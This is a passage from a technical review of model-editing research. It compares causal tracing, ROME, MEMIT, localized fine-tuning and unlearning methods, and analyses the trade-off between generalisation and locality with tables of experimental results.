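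The penalty's strength needs tuning for each model and dataset. In GPT-2 XL on CounterFact, tripling it from the lowest setting reduced KL divergence from 0.97 to 0.76, but accuracy on paraphrases fell from 60.0% to 46.3%. In GPT-J on zsRE, sparse targets reduced accuracy on the edited facts from 96.6% to 89.1%.

After 10,000 CounterFact edits in one batch, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached 59.0% accuracy with sparse targets, compared with 5.7% with MEMIT. Even with sparse targets, the model's most probable first token stayed the same on only 19.7% of unrelated prompts (top-1 overlap).

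## Whether knowing where a fact is held tells one where to edit

MEMIT and the methods built on it usually edit a range of layers that causal tracing suggested. The reasoning behind that choice has three premises:

1. Causal tracing finds the internal states that carry a fact.
2. The weights that produce those states store the fact.
3. The weights that store a fact are the best ones to change.

If all three are true, someone who wants to change a model's output so that it places the Space Needle in Paris should trace the fact and edit the layer where the trace peaks.

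Tracing gives good evidence about states but no direct evidence about weights, because it leaves the weights unchanged. However, one can test whether tracing shows where to edit without settling where a fact is stored. If it does, an edit at a given layer should work better for facts with a strong trace there than for facts with a weak one.

### Traces and edits of 652 facts

Hase and colleagues tested this on GPT-J, which has 28 layers. They took about a tenth of CounterFact and kept the 652 facts that the model completed correctly, so that there was something to locate in every case. For each fact and layer, they restored the MLP outputs of five neighbouring layers and recorded the fraction of the lost probability that returned, at the token where the effect was largest. They then used ROME to edit each fact separately at nine different layers and measured success with the rewrite score.

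Many of the traces peaked at layers 1–3 or 16–20, outside the range that ROME and MEMIT normally edit. Yet edits at layer 6, ROME's usual choice for this model, had an average rewrite score of 99%. Across the 652 facts, the correlation between the trace at layer 6 and edit success there was −0.13, so facts with stronger traces were slightly harder to edit. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero.

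The researchers also fitted regressions to predict the rewrite score. The layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance and the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%. Together they explained 94.8%, which is 0.1 percentage points more than the layer alone.

The 94.7% figure makes the choice of layer look more important than it is. ROME averaged above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so most of the variance probably comes from failures at layer 28. Scores this high also leave little for tracing to predict. Scores with more room to vary are a fairer test, and tracing did only slightly better on them. The layer explained 27.9% of the variance for paraphrases and 1.1% for neighbourhood prompts, and tracing added 2.4 and 0.5 points respectively. Most of the differences between facts on these two scores therefore have some other cause.

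The result barely changed when Hase and colleagues used zsRE or GPT-2 XL, restored ten layers instead of five, measured the trace only at the last subject token, or located facts by setting MLP outputs to zero. They also considered whether facts might be spread so widely that an edit at any layer reaches part of the fact. They tested this on the 74 facts with the most concentrated traces, in which at most three other layers had at least half the peak effect, and found that tracing added 0.2 points.

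### Tasks that resemble tracing more closely

Because tracing restores a true answer from a noisy input, while ROME inserts a false answer for a clean one, Hase and colleagues tried four other tasks, some closer to what tracing does. Their example is the prompt "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in", where the true answer is Spain and the false one is Sweden. They used ROME, MEMIT over five layers, and constrained fine-tuning of either one layer or five. The table gives the range of the layer's contribution across these four methods, and the largest contribution from tracing with any of them.

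| Task | Aim of the edit | Variance explained by layer (%) | Most that tracing added (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error injection (the original task) | Make "Sweden" likely | 67.7–94.7 | 0.2 |
| Tracing reversal | Give the noisy prompt's answer to the clean prompt | 6.7–75.1 | 1.5 |
| Fact erasure | Make "Spain" unlikely | 64.3–92.5 | 0.3 |
| Fact amplification | Make "Spain" more likely | 38.3–90.5 | 1.1 |
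| Fact forcing | Make "Spain" likely despite noise on the subject | 34.5–69.7 | 3.2 |

Tracing added almost nothing for erasure. This result is the most damaging to the argument, because anyone removing private data from a model would expect knowing its location to help. Fact forcing, the only task that uses tracing's noisy input, showed the clearest link between tracing results and editing success. But it has little practical use, and even there the choice of layer predicted success much better than tracing did.

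### Why the averages agreed

These results are compatible with the earlier sweep of GPT-2 XL, in which average traces and average edit results peaked in the same region. Suppose that a network's structure makes layer 6 the best place to edit any fact, and that traces scatter around layer 6 for unrelated reasons. The two averages will then peak together, even though the trace for an individual fact doesn't help anyone choose where to edit it. Datta and colleagues found that one fixed layer works almost as well as the best layer for each fact, which is consistent with this explanation.

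Agreement between averages is also fairly weak evidence, because there is only one pair of curves per model, and two curves that both rise and fall can easily peak in the same region. The best region to edit also depends on the score. To measure damage to a subject's other properties, Hase and colleagues had the unedited model write short descriptions of each subject, then checked how much less probable those descriptions became after the edit. Later layers generally did better on this score, mostly reversing the pattern on the other scores.

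They conclude that where a model carries information as it processes a prompt, which tracing measures, is a different question from where a change to the weights best alters the answer. They suggest that an edit to one layer can override information that has built up over five or ten others. They still credit tracing with showing that the last subject token matters, and ROME does work best there, but they note that testing this choice fact by fact would give stronger evidence than averages. Their experiments cover short English statements and two models with at most 6 billion parameters, and they don't rule out that another way of locating facts could help.

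### Fine-tuning at 160 locations

ROME and MEMIT are designed for MLP layers, so their results might not apply to other methods. Yang et al. tested the choice of location with ordinary fine-tuning. In each of the 32 layers of LLaMA-3-8B, they trained either the whole layer, the attention, the MLP, the up-projection or the down-projection, and froze everything else. They trained each of these 160 locations separately on 1,000 zsRE facts. They also ran the sweep on Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B.

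Edits at nearly every location had almost perfect success rates, but they generalised to paraphrases best in early layers, around 3 to 8. Generalisation then fell before rising to a smaller peak around layers 20 to 25. Training a whole layer or a whole MLP improved generalisation, while training a single projection matrix preserved general abilities better, especially in later layers.

Yang et al. prioritised general abilities because extra training examples with varied wording can improve generalisation afterwards. They chose the down-projection of layer 22 for LLaMA, the down-projection of layer 6 for Qwen, and all of layer 23 for Mistral. In LLaMA-3-8B, MEMIT edits layers 4 to 8, which lie inside the region where fine-tuning generalised best. The usual layers are therefore a reasonable choice if paraphrases matter most, but a worse one if general abilities do.

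A model could store the original fact in a few layers and still be able to learn a new answer almost anywhere, so the sweep doesn't show that facts have no particular location. But in that case, a successful edit doesn't indicate where the original fact was stored.

Other update rules are more sensitive to location. RLEdit trains a hypernetwork by reinforcement learning, and UltraEdit calculates the weight change directly with simple linear algebra. Yang et al. moved both methods from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 to the 14-billion-parameter version. When they kept the same layer numbers, success was 8.9% for RLEdit and 12.5% for UltraEdit. Success rose to 30.5% and 34.2% when they chose layers at the same relative depth. Their own fine-tuning method reached at least 99% with either choice of layers.

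### The order of training

Yang et al. attribute much of fine-tuning's poor reputation in model editing to the order in which earlier studies trained on the facts. Those studies trained on each fact until the model had learned it, then moved to the next without returning to earlier ones, whereas ordinary training passes over the whole set several times.

In one comparison, Yang et al. changed only the order and still updated the weights after each fact. The table shows results for FT-M, a form of fine-tuning that trains on the whole answer, with 1,000 zsRE facts. Each cell gives the percentage before and after the change in order.

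| Model | Success | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 75.3 → 99.7 | 67.2 → 91.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 41.1 → 100 | 24.6 → 83.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.7 → 99.8 | 34.6 → 77.6 |

To see how facts were lost, they divided the 1,000 facts into five groups. At the end of training with the old order, LLaMA gave the new answer for 96% of the last group but only 51% of the first. With repeated passes, all five groups ended between 97% and 99%. Combining several facts in each update then reduced the damage to general abilities, but also slightly reduced generalisation.

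Another problem was that FT-L, a constrained version of fine-tuning that many editing papers used for comparison, trains only on the last token of the answer. Its success rate stayed below 1% with either order.

The resulting method, LocFT-BF, combines repeated passes, grouped updates and a location chosen from the sweep. Yang et al. compared it with six other methods on 3,000 edits, using free generation to score the answers. The table gives some of the zsRE results, and each cell shows success, accuracy on paraphrases and the average score on five general tasks, all in percent.

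| Method | LLaMA-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | – / – / 57.3 | – / – / 44.8 | – / – / 58.5 |
| MEMIT | 26.2 / 23.3 / 25.7 | 24.3 / 19.6 / 18.1 | 39.6 / 32.1 / 47.9 |
| AlphaEdit | 64.5 / 40.6 / 54.7 | 3.3 / 3.0 / 15.1 | 2.7 / 2.3 / 16.3 |
| RLEdit | 66.7 / 59.4 / 57.4 | 26.1 / 19.5 / 21.3 | 54.6 / 47.6 / 60.7 |
| UltraEdit | 34.9 / 22.7 / 55.9 | 40.4 / 23.4 / 44.2 | 40.1 / 19.8 / 59.3 |
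| LocFT-BF | 99.0 / 75.8 / 57.0 | 98.9 / 49.6 / 42.7 | 98.9 / 74.4 / 59.1 |

Across three datasets and three models, LocFT-BF's success was on average 33.7 points higher than the next-best method's. It took less than a second per edit, while MEMIT and AlphaEdit took about ten seconds. The main exception was CounterFact, where the paraphrase prompts begin with unrelated text. Qwen answered only 11.8% of these prompts correctly after editing with LocFT-BF, compared with 40.9% after editing with MEMIT, which includes random prefixes when it computes an edit. Adding such prefixes to the fine-tuning data raised LocFT-BF's score to 44.9%.

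Part of LocFT-BF's advantage may come from the conditions of the comparison, since it returns to every fact several times, whereas methods such as AlphaEdit process facts in sequence and can't revisit earlier ones. Yang et al. reply that real corrections rarely arrive strictly one at a time, and that training takes little enough compute to repeat on all past edits whenever a new one arrives. This is reasonable if the developer can keep every past edit. AlphaEdit's 2.7% on Qwen also seems too low to represent the method in general, since it reached 78.8% on the same model in the tests of sparse targets, which inserted 2,000 zsRE facts in one batch. Editing in sequence or unsuitable settings may explain the difference.

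The largest test inserted 100,000 zsRE facts into a Qwen2.5 model with 72 billion parameters. The edited model gave the new answer for 99.8% of the facts and for 57.6% of the paraphrases. Its average score on the general tasks fell from 64.8% to 62.5%. A full sweep of such a large model would have required too much computation, so Yang et al. relied on the location found in the 7-billion-parameter version. In a smaller test with 1,000 facts, editing at the same layer number and editing at the same relative depth each had a success rate over 98%.

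### What remains of the older comparisons

The claim that located edits beat fine-tuning is now much narrower than it was. Much of the forgetting that had seemed inevitable when fine-tuning on long sequences of edits happened because training never returned to the earlier facts.

The order of training does not explain some of the older results. ROME outperformed constrained fine-tuning in tests of single edits, where there is only one fact to train on. In the 2022 test of 10,000 facts, fine-tuning optimised all the facts in one run and still did much worse than MEMIT, perhaps because of the choice of layer or the penalty on large weights.

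LocFT-BF also depends on choosing a location, as any locate-then-edit method does, but it chooses by trial instead of by tracing. Yang et al. compared it with fine-tuning all the parameters in the same training software, again on 3,000 zsRE facts. In LLaMA, full fine-tuning generalised better, with 87.6% on paraphrases against 79.1%, but it reduced the average score on general tasks from 57.3% to 40.4%, while LocFT-BF reduced it only to 56.0%. Full fine-tuning did more damage in Mistral, where it left a score of 16.1%, but caused no loss on these tasks in Qwen. Restricting the edit therefore protected performance on general tasks in two of the three models.

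### Editing the lookup mechanism

A defender of the original argument can reply that causal tracing identifies the wrong components. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) divides recall into two stages. Early MLP layers look up a subject's properties and add them to the residual stream, and later components extract the property needed to answer the prompt. Methods that rank components by their effect on the output tend to select those in the extraction stage. Editing there can block the usual prompt but leave the old fact in the residual stream, where other prompts can still elicit it.

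To find the lookup layers, they used facts about the sports of 1,567 athletes and trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict an athlete's sport from the model's internal state after each layer. They chose the layers over which the probes became much more accurate, which were layers 2 to 7 in Gemma-7B and layers 2 to 8 in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. CounterFact has too many different answers for this approach, so for that dataset they first identified the components that act directly on the output, then the MLP layers whose influence passes through those components.

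The researchers then fine-tuned only the selected parts on a mixture of the new answers, facts to preserve and ordinary text. On the prompt used for training, the edits worked about equally well at all locations. When they asked about the edited athletes in multiple-choice form, models edited in the lookup layers gave the new answer over 40 percentage points more often than models edited elsewhere.

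In a further test, each edited model was retrained on the true sports of half the edited athletes, then asked about the other half. If an edit had only hidden the old facts, this retraining should bring them back. It recovered up to 63% of the answers after edits chosen by causal tracing, but only about 20% after edits to the lookup layers. Similarly, after edits chosen by tracing, probes could still read the original sport from the early layers almost perfectly.

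In another experiment, Guo and colleagues tried to make the models forget the sport of every basketball player. The next table gives accuracies in percent. Lower is better in the first two columns, which cover basketball players.

| Parts trained | Usual prompt | Multiple choice | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by causal tracing | 20.1 | 84.9 | 61.1 |
| Lookup layers | 0.2 | 11.0 | 61.3 |
| Random parts | 95.2 | 82.2 | 61.2 |
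| All MLP layers | 0.0 | 27.9 | 60.6 |
| Whole model | 0.0 | 19.6 | 59.5 |

The lookup layers gave the best result, but training the whole model came fairly close and did far better than tracing. The table is stronger evidence against selecting parts by tracing than for locating facts in general. The same is true of the relearning test, where Guo and colleagues describe the whole model, all MLP layers and even random selections as competitive with the lookup layers. On CounterFact, retraining recovered no more than 7% of the answers at any location, so the test could hardly distinguish between locations.

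Their version of tracing also differs from the one that guided ROME. In Gemma-7B it picked out late MLP layers, whereas Meng and colleagues found a peak at the last subject token in earlier layers. In Llama-3-8B, the lookup layers from 2 to 8 include the ones MEMIT edits and nearly match the layers where Yang et al. found the best generalisation. Probes and a sweep of edits thus identify the same early region, although they use different facts and methods. This agreement is the best evidence that understanding recall helps in choosing where to edit. It concerns a region that suits a whole model, so it is compatible with the finding that individual traces don't predict how well individual edits work.

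### Locations that depend on the question

Another possible fault lies in the assumption that each fact has one fixed location. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, searched for the knowledge neurons of the same fact under different wordings and measured their agreement:

consistency = neurons found for at least two wordings / neurons found for any wording

If one wording gives neurons A, B and C and another gives C, D and E, the consistency score is 1/5, or 0.2. The researchers used three search methods and called a fact inconsistent if its score fell below a threshold. All three methods classed the same 42% of facts as inconsistent in GPT-2, 55% in LLaMA2-7b and 77% in LLaMA3-8b. The threshold is partly arbitrary, but even the facts classed as consistent in LLaMA3-8b had average scores below 0.2.

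Noise in the search could produce low agreement even if the fact had a fixed location. The lenient measure and the three methods reduce this risk, although the methods might share errors. An erasure experiment gives better evidence. Chen and colleagues set the weights of the neurons found for one wording to zero in LLaMA3-8b. For inconsistent facts, the erasure succeeded on 34% of the prompts with that wording but only 4% of those with other wordings. For consistent facts, the figures were 28% and 30%. The neurons for an inconsistent fact therefore affect the answer, but mainly for the wording that identified them.

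Erasing the neurons for all wordings together raised success on other wordings from 4% to 40%. However, locality fell from 0.90 to 0.50, and perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts ordinary text, more than doubled.

Chen and colleagues conclude that neurons correspond to questions rather than facts, and that attention selects the neurons for each question. An editing method based on this idea improved erasure in LLaMA3-8b by 8% and 9% over two baselines. A more accurate account of where facts are held can help somewhat with editing, but this account contradicts the premise that a fixed set of weights stores each fact.

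ROME largely avoids the problem because it edits at the end of the subject's name, where the key doesn't depend on how the prompt continues.

### From a successful edit back to a location

Researchers often reason in reverse, taking a successful edit as evidence that they have found where a model represents something. Wang and Veitch (2025) tested this inference on truthfulness in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, using a 7-billion-parameter model with 1,024 attention heads. An earlier method had used probes to select the 16 heads whose outputs best distinguished true from false answers. Adding a fixed vector to the outputs of those heads made the model more truthful.

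At first the inference seemed sound. With this kind of edit, the selected heads did much better than random sets of 16, which often had no noticeable effect. But the same data determined both the choice of heads and the vectors added to them, so heads with poor probes also received poor edits. Wang and Veitch therefore looked for the best possible edit at each location. They trained a small change to the attention layer's output,

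change = (a · o) W b

where o contains the outputs of all the heads in a layer, W is the layer's output matrix, and a and b are learned vectors. Only the entries of b that belong to the chosen heads could differ from zero. The training raised the probability of truthful answers relative to untruthful ones.

With these edits, the 16 selected heads did about as well as training all the heads, but the random sets often did equally well. Without that comparison, the result for the selected heads would normally count as excellent evidence for the location. Wang and Veitch then tried 24 randomly chosen heads one at a time. Five of them each matched training all the heads, and none of those five had a high probe accuracy.

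The edits were only partly restricted to one head, because the restriction applies to b, which determines where the edit adds information, while a can read from every head in the layer. Truthfulness is also a broad habit, so the result might not hold for a single fact. Editing the selected heads still gave slightly better multiple-choice scores, so those heads may have some special connection with what the model knows. Even so, the experiment shows that we can't use a successful edit to identify a location unless edits elsewhere fail. The same caution applies to image classifiers, where random masks matched the learned ones except when the edits were very small.

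Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain how an edit can work in a place that the model doesn't use for the task. Their example is a network that takes a number x, computes three hidden values and returns x:

h = (x, 0, x)

output = 0 · h₁ + 2 · h₂ + 1 · h₃

The third hidden value carries x to the output. The first varies with x but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero, so it is called dormant.

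Suppose x is 1, so h = (1, 0, 1), and a researcher patches in information from a run with x = 5, where h = (5, 0, 5). The patch changes h only along the direction (1, 1, 0). The two runs differ by 4 in the first value and 0 in the second, and the patch spreads this difference equally over both, adding 2 to each. This gives h = (3, 2, 1) and an output of 2 · 2 + 1 = 5. The output is now the same as in the run with x = 5, as intended, even though the patch did not change the third value, which normally carries the number.

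In each MLP layer of GPT-2 XL, the down-projection matrix turns 6,400 entries into 1,600, so at least 4,800 dimensions of its input have no effect on its output. Makelov and colleagues found directions in these layers that made the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". The effect disappeared when they removed the part of each direction that the matrix ignores. Replacing the entire input to the matrix also had a negligible effect, which suggests that the layer contributed little to the original answer.

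ROME can work in the same way. Its formula doesn't require the original matrix to have used the direction that the edit responds to, so the edit can rely on a signal that the unedited layer ignored. Makelov and colleagues approximated ROME edits by changes along a single direction of the matrix's input and found a close match in layers 20 to 35. When they removed the part of the direction that the original matrix ignores, all the rewrite scores fell below 0.001. This gives a mechanism for Hase and colleagues' result, since an edit that creates a new route to the answer doesn't need the old fact to be in the same layer.

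Such a route is acceptable for editing, because the purpose is to change the model. However, the edit's success does not show that the layer held the original fact. The match does not prove that every ROME edit works this way. The comparison tested only whether the new answer became more likely and how much the layer's outputs changed, and did not check related facts.

Some directions pass the same test. In GPT-2 Small, the researchers looked for a direction that encodes which of two names should complete a sentence. A direction in an MLP layer reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, but by only 13.5% after they removed the part that doesn't affect the layer's output. For a direction in the residual stream, removing the part that doesn't affect the relevant attention heads lowered the reduction only from 140.7% to 127.5%. A reduction above 100% means that the model preferred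 the wrong name on average.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that this definition of an illusion also covers intuitive and desirable explanations. They attribute the illusions found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the labels are artificial in the three-value network, where rotating the hidden values would turn the "illusory" direction into the one that carries the number. They argue that a real transformer doesn't allow such a rotation within a single layer, because it would have to mix the layer's values with the residual stream. The objection weakens the test as a general way to tell real features from false ones, but the example of the five interchangeable attention heads doesn't depend on that definition.

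## Why generalisation and locality pull against each other

Edits at many places in a network can produce the desired answer. They differ more in how far the change spreads to other inputs than in whether they succeed. For an edit to a single matrix, ROME's update formula gives this spread exactly.

### The carry-over ratio

ROME adds the following change to a down-projection matrix W, where k is the subject's key, v is the wanted value and C is the key covariance:

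Δ = (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

Suppose the model then reads another text, whose key at this layer is k′. The layer's output for that text shifts by

Δk′ = (v − Wk) · c(k, k′)

c(k, k′) = (kᵀC⁻¹k′) / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

The residual v − Wk is the same for every input. The carry-over ratio c(k, k′) is the fraction of the edit's effect on the edited key k that also applies to another key k′, so it equals 1 when k′ = k. After the Space Needle edit, this ratio should also be 1 for a paraphrase of the request and 0 for a question about Pike Place Market.

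In the 2×2 example, C is [[4, 0], [0, 1]] and k is (1, 1), so C⁻¹k is (0.25, 1) and the denominator is 1.25. The paraphrase has the key (1, 0.9) and the neighbour has the key (1, 0).

| Key | Carry-over ratio | Ratio without covariance weighting |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase (1, 0.9) | 1.15 / 1.25 = 0.92 | 1.9 / 2 = 0.95 |
| Neighbour (1, 0) | 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.20 | 1 / 2 = 0.50 |

The neighbour resembles the edited key only in the first entry, which is large in most ordinary keys. The covariance weighting discounts that resemblance, so the neighbour receives much less of the change. The paraphrase also receives slightly less.

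The location of an edit determines how far apart the inputs' keys are, and the update rule determines how the edit uses that distance. No update rule can treat two inputs differently if they have the same key, and a poor rule can fail to separate inputs even when their keys are far apart.

The answer changes only when the shift is large enough to put the new object ahead of the old one, so a ratio of 0.2 doesn't mean a 20% chance of a wrong answer. *Keys to Robust Edits* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) turns this into two conditions on kᵀC⁻¹k′, assuming for simplicity that the edited layer affects the prediction through a single attention layer. This quantity must stay above one bound for every rewording and below another for every unrelated text. Both bounds are inversely proportional to the length of the new value, so a longer value helps the edit reach distant paraphrases but also changes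 the answers to more neighbouring prompts.

### The 2022 comparison on CounterFact

The classic example of the conflict comes from Meng and colleagues, who compared methods on 7,500 single edits to GPT-2 XL. The table gives scores in percent, with the harmonic mean in the last column.

| Method | Success | Paraphrases | Neighbourhood | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22 | 25 | 78 | 30.5 |
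| Fine-tuning | 100 | 88 | 40 | 65.1 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 99 | 49 | 70 | 66.9 |
| MEND | 99 | 65 | 38 | 57.9 |
| MEND trained on CounterFact | 100 | 97 | 6 | 14.9 |
| ROME | 100 | 96 | 75 | 89.2 |

Both forms of fine-tuning adjust one layer, but the constrained form limits how far each weight can move. It scored 30 points higher than the unconstrained form on neighbourhood prompts but 39 points lower on paraphrases. Training MEND on CounterFact instead greatly improved the paraphrase score but nearly eliminated correct answers about neighbouring subjects.

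CounterFact's neighbourhood prompts all concern subjects other than the edited one. ROME seems to avoid the conflict on these prompts, where its score is within three points of the unedited model's. *Uncovering Overfitting in Large Language Model Editing* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2024) introduces EVOKE, a test set that also includes other questions about the edited subject. For example, after an edit that makes Steve Jobs the founder of Microsoft, the model is asked when Microsoft was founded. The last two columns below show how often the correct answer remained more probable than the edit's new object, again for GPT-2 XL.

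| Method | Paraphrases | Other subject, same relation | Same subject, other relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.8 | 79.6 | 85.6 |
| Fine-tuning | 85.9 | 40.8 | 51.3 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 45.6 | 70.1 | 77.1 |
| MEND | 57.5 | 44.7 | 36.0 |
| ROME | 96.3 | 77.2 | 21.8 |
| MEMIT | 92.7 | 77.8 | 26.0 |

ROME has the best paraphrase score and the worst score in the last column. The carry-over ratio explains both. Because the key at "Microsoft" doesn't depend on the rest of the prompt, a paraphrase and a question about the founding date have nearly the same key, so both receive nearly the whole change. Only the new value can make later layers change the answer to the paraphrase without changing the answer about the founding date.

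Newer models show the same pattern. Ye and colleagues used MEMIT to edit three models with between 7 and 9 billion parameters, including Qwen3.5-9B. The edited models preferred the new object to the correct answer on 70% to 75% of other questions about the same subject. They did so on 18% to 21% of questions about other subjects, not far above the 10% to 16% for the unedited models.

Coinciding keys also make it hard to edit two facts about one subject. *MEMIT-Merge* (2025) points out that MEMIT computes the same key for every edit to a subject, so that key has to return several different values. When the edits are made one after another, the later one damages the earlier one. *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters* (2025) reports that the first of two edits to GPT-J succeeded significantly less often when both concerned the same subject, and that the cosine similarity between their keys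 was close to 1.

### How close real keys are

Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, derived the same ratio and measured it between 128 CounterFact subjects in every layer of 11 models. Most values were close to 0, as locality requires, but the distribution had long tails. Measured by kurtosis, the values clustered more tightly around 0 in larger models and earlier layers. A few extreme values can also raise kurtosis, so it is only a rough guide to overlap.

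Hu and colleagues' most striking cases come from the first layer. The ratio between the poet Vladimir Mayakovsky and the dissident Vladimir Bukovsky was above 0.95 in four models, and in GPT-J it was 1.00, as it was between "Windows 8.1" and "Mac OS X 10.1". Hu and colleagues take this as a sign that the model binds related knowledge together. A simpler explanation is that GPT-J's attention and MLP layers work in parallel, so the first MLP layer receives nothing from earlier tokens, and any two names that end in the same token have the same key. Editing methods rarely use the first layer, so these cases mainly show how strongly the location affects the keys.

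How similar a paraphrase's key is to the original key depends on what the paraphrase changes. In *Beyond the Covariance Trap*, Liu, Si and colleagues (2026) kept the subject's name and turned statements into questions or instructions. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the keys for these versions had an average cosine similarity of 0.88 to 0.92, compared with 0.04 for the keys of two different subjects. Yan and colleagues changed the name itself or the text before it. They measured similarity in LLaMA-2 with the covariance weighting, scaled so that the original key scores 1. The last column gives ROME's success on the changed prompts.

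| Change to the prompt | Weighted similarity | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 100.0 |
| 512 tokens of unrelated text added | 0.2 to 0.9 | 89.8 |
| Subject reworded, e.g. "Republic of Slovenia" | Mostly below 0.4 | 61.0 |
| Subject's tokens shuffled | Mostly below 0.4, often near random | 13.0 |

Success falls in roughly the order that the formula predicts. It stays fairly high for reworded subjects, which suggests that less than half of the change is often enough to alter the answer. This helps the edit work on paraphrases, but it also makes the edit more likely to alter answers about neighbours by mistake.

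Yan and colleagues also searched about 80 million tokens of Wikipedia text for unrelated passages with keys close to a CounterFact subject's. The closest match for Michael Jordan was a passage ending in "Kobe", the name of another basketball player. For the BMW Z3, it was a passage about a Toyota Celica. These are the worst cases from a very large search, and their scores aren't on the same scale as the paraphrase scores, so they show that near-collisions exist but not how often they matter.

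Two other studies link overlap to damage. *Repeated Shared Access Enables Grokking* (2026) edited facts in a model with an added memory and checked other facts held in the same part of that memory. An edit changed 5% of these other facts when the cosine similarity between their internal states and the edited fact's was below 0.2, 21% when it was between 0.2 and 0.4, and 50% when it was between 0.4 and 0.6. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) found that overlap between new and stored keys predicts what a model forgets in fine-tuning. When the new subjects were named with random identifiers, which overlap little with real names, forgetting stayed between 0 and 4 percentage points even at the largest scale tested, a million, but it rose sharply when the names were meaningful.

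### Whether the covariance weighting helps

Liu and colleagues argue that the covariance weighting does more harm than good. It can magnify the difference between a paraphrase's key and the edited key when that difference lies in directions that are rare among ordinary keys. They also consider the protection it gives other subjects unnecessary, because different subjects' keys are almost perpendicular without the weighting.

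Their proof has a gap. It assumes that kᵀC⁻¹δ is about zero, but the carry-over ratio for the paraphrase is

c(k, k + δ) = 1 + (kᵀC⁻¹δ) / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

If the assumption held, the ratio would be 1 and the paraphrase would receive the whole change. The weighting can raise or lower the ratio. In the 2×2 example, it lowers the ratio for the paraphrase key (1, 0.9) from 0.95 to 0.92 but raises it for (0.9, 1) from 0.95 to 0.98.

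Better evidence comes from measurements by Liu and colleagues, who edited several facts about one subject together. A change of wording then shifted the layer's output by 26.1 on average with the weighting and 17.4 without it. The model lost the new answers when random noise exceeded about 23.3. For single facts that threshold was 92.9, so the problem they describe mainly affects several edits to one subject. Removing the weighting by replacing C with the identity matrix also changes the strength of the penalty, which may explain part of the difference between 26.1 and 17.4.

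Their method, RoSE, drops the weighting and computes each target from several wordings. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it raised accuracy on paraphrases from 52.8% to 63.8% compared with MEMIT-Merge, while locality fell only from 63.8% to 63.3%. Removing either component made the results worse. But an average cosine of 0.04 gives little information about the rare close neighbours that Hu and colleagues found. They also found that keys in the last layer of two Llama models tended to be perpendicular only after the weighting was applied, so dropping it may be safe in some layers and harmful in others.

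### Settings that move an edit along the trade-off

Most editing methods have at least one setting that exchanges generalisation for locality. In MEMIT it is λ, the weight on old knowledge. For a single fact, the fraction of the change that reaches a key k′ becomes

(kᵀC⁻¹k′) / (λ + kᵀC⁻¹k)

With λ = 1, the paraphrase in the 2×2 example receives 0.51 of the change and the neighbour 0.11, instead of 0.92 and 0.20. Both fall by the same factor, so changing λ scales the edit without separating the two keys any better.

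Jeong, Kim and Kang (2026), in *KLOD*, provide a similar setting for fine-tuning. Ordinary training keeps pushing the target's probability p towards 1. KLOD stops once p reaches a threshold α, by using the loss

max(0, log(α / (1 − α)) − log(p / (1 − p)))

A second term preserves the relative probabilities of all the other tokens. If "Seattle" was ten times as likely as "Portland" before the edit, it should still be ten times as likely after the edit makes "Paris" more likely than both. A third term preserves the model's predictions at earlier positions in the prompt.

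*MetaKE* (2026) tested a more direct approach by adding prompts about neighbouring subjects to the loss. The table lists the main settings and their drawbacks.

| Setting | Change | What improves | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask size (vision transformer) | Fewer weights | Locality | Generalisation |
| λ (MEMIT on GPT-J) | Higher | Locality and fluency | Success and generalisation |
| Layer (fine-tuning LLaMA-3-8B) | Earlier | Accuracy on paraphrases | General abilities |
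| Limit on weight changes (Zhang and colleagues) | Looser | Success and paraphrases | More unwanted uses of the new object |
| Threshold α (Jeong and colleagues) | 0.85 to 1.0 | Generalisation, from 47.4% to 62.4% | Locality, from 44.8% to 19.5% |
| Neighbour prompts (*MetaKE*) | Five added | Locality, by 0.45 points | 0.40 points each of success and generalisation, and 49% more time |
| Pictures of the same error | Two or three instead of one | Overall results | More labelled examples |
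| Paraphrases in the edit (Zhang and colleagues) | Added | Paraphrases | All the other EVOKE tests |

More examples help only if they show where the edit should stop. When Zhang and colleagues added paraphrases to MEMIT's edits, they strengthened the model's tendency to give the new object whenever the subject and relation appeared. Adding true facts about the same subject improved every test of unwanted spread, but someone has to supply those facts. Editing many unrelated facts in one batch made little difference, because each fact still had only its own few examples.

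Some settings improve generalisation or locality with little apparent harm to the other. MEMIT searches for its target vector with a learning rate of 0.5. Ye and colleagues found that this rate produces vectors far longer than normal ones, even after MEMIT rescales them. On Llama-3.1-8B, lowering the rate to 0.01 worked better on every measure than a version of MEMIT with three extra constraints designed to prevent overfitting. The higher rate had remained in use because it makes editing faster and the search still reaches the requested answer.

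### Why a curve says more than an average

In the 2022 comparison, fine-tuning and constrained fine-tuning have almost equal overall scores (65.1 and 66.9), but fine-tuning damages neighbouring facts, while constrained fine-tuning often fails on paraphrases. Someone correcting a single urgent error might accept damage to neighbouring facts, but someone making thousands of edits could not.

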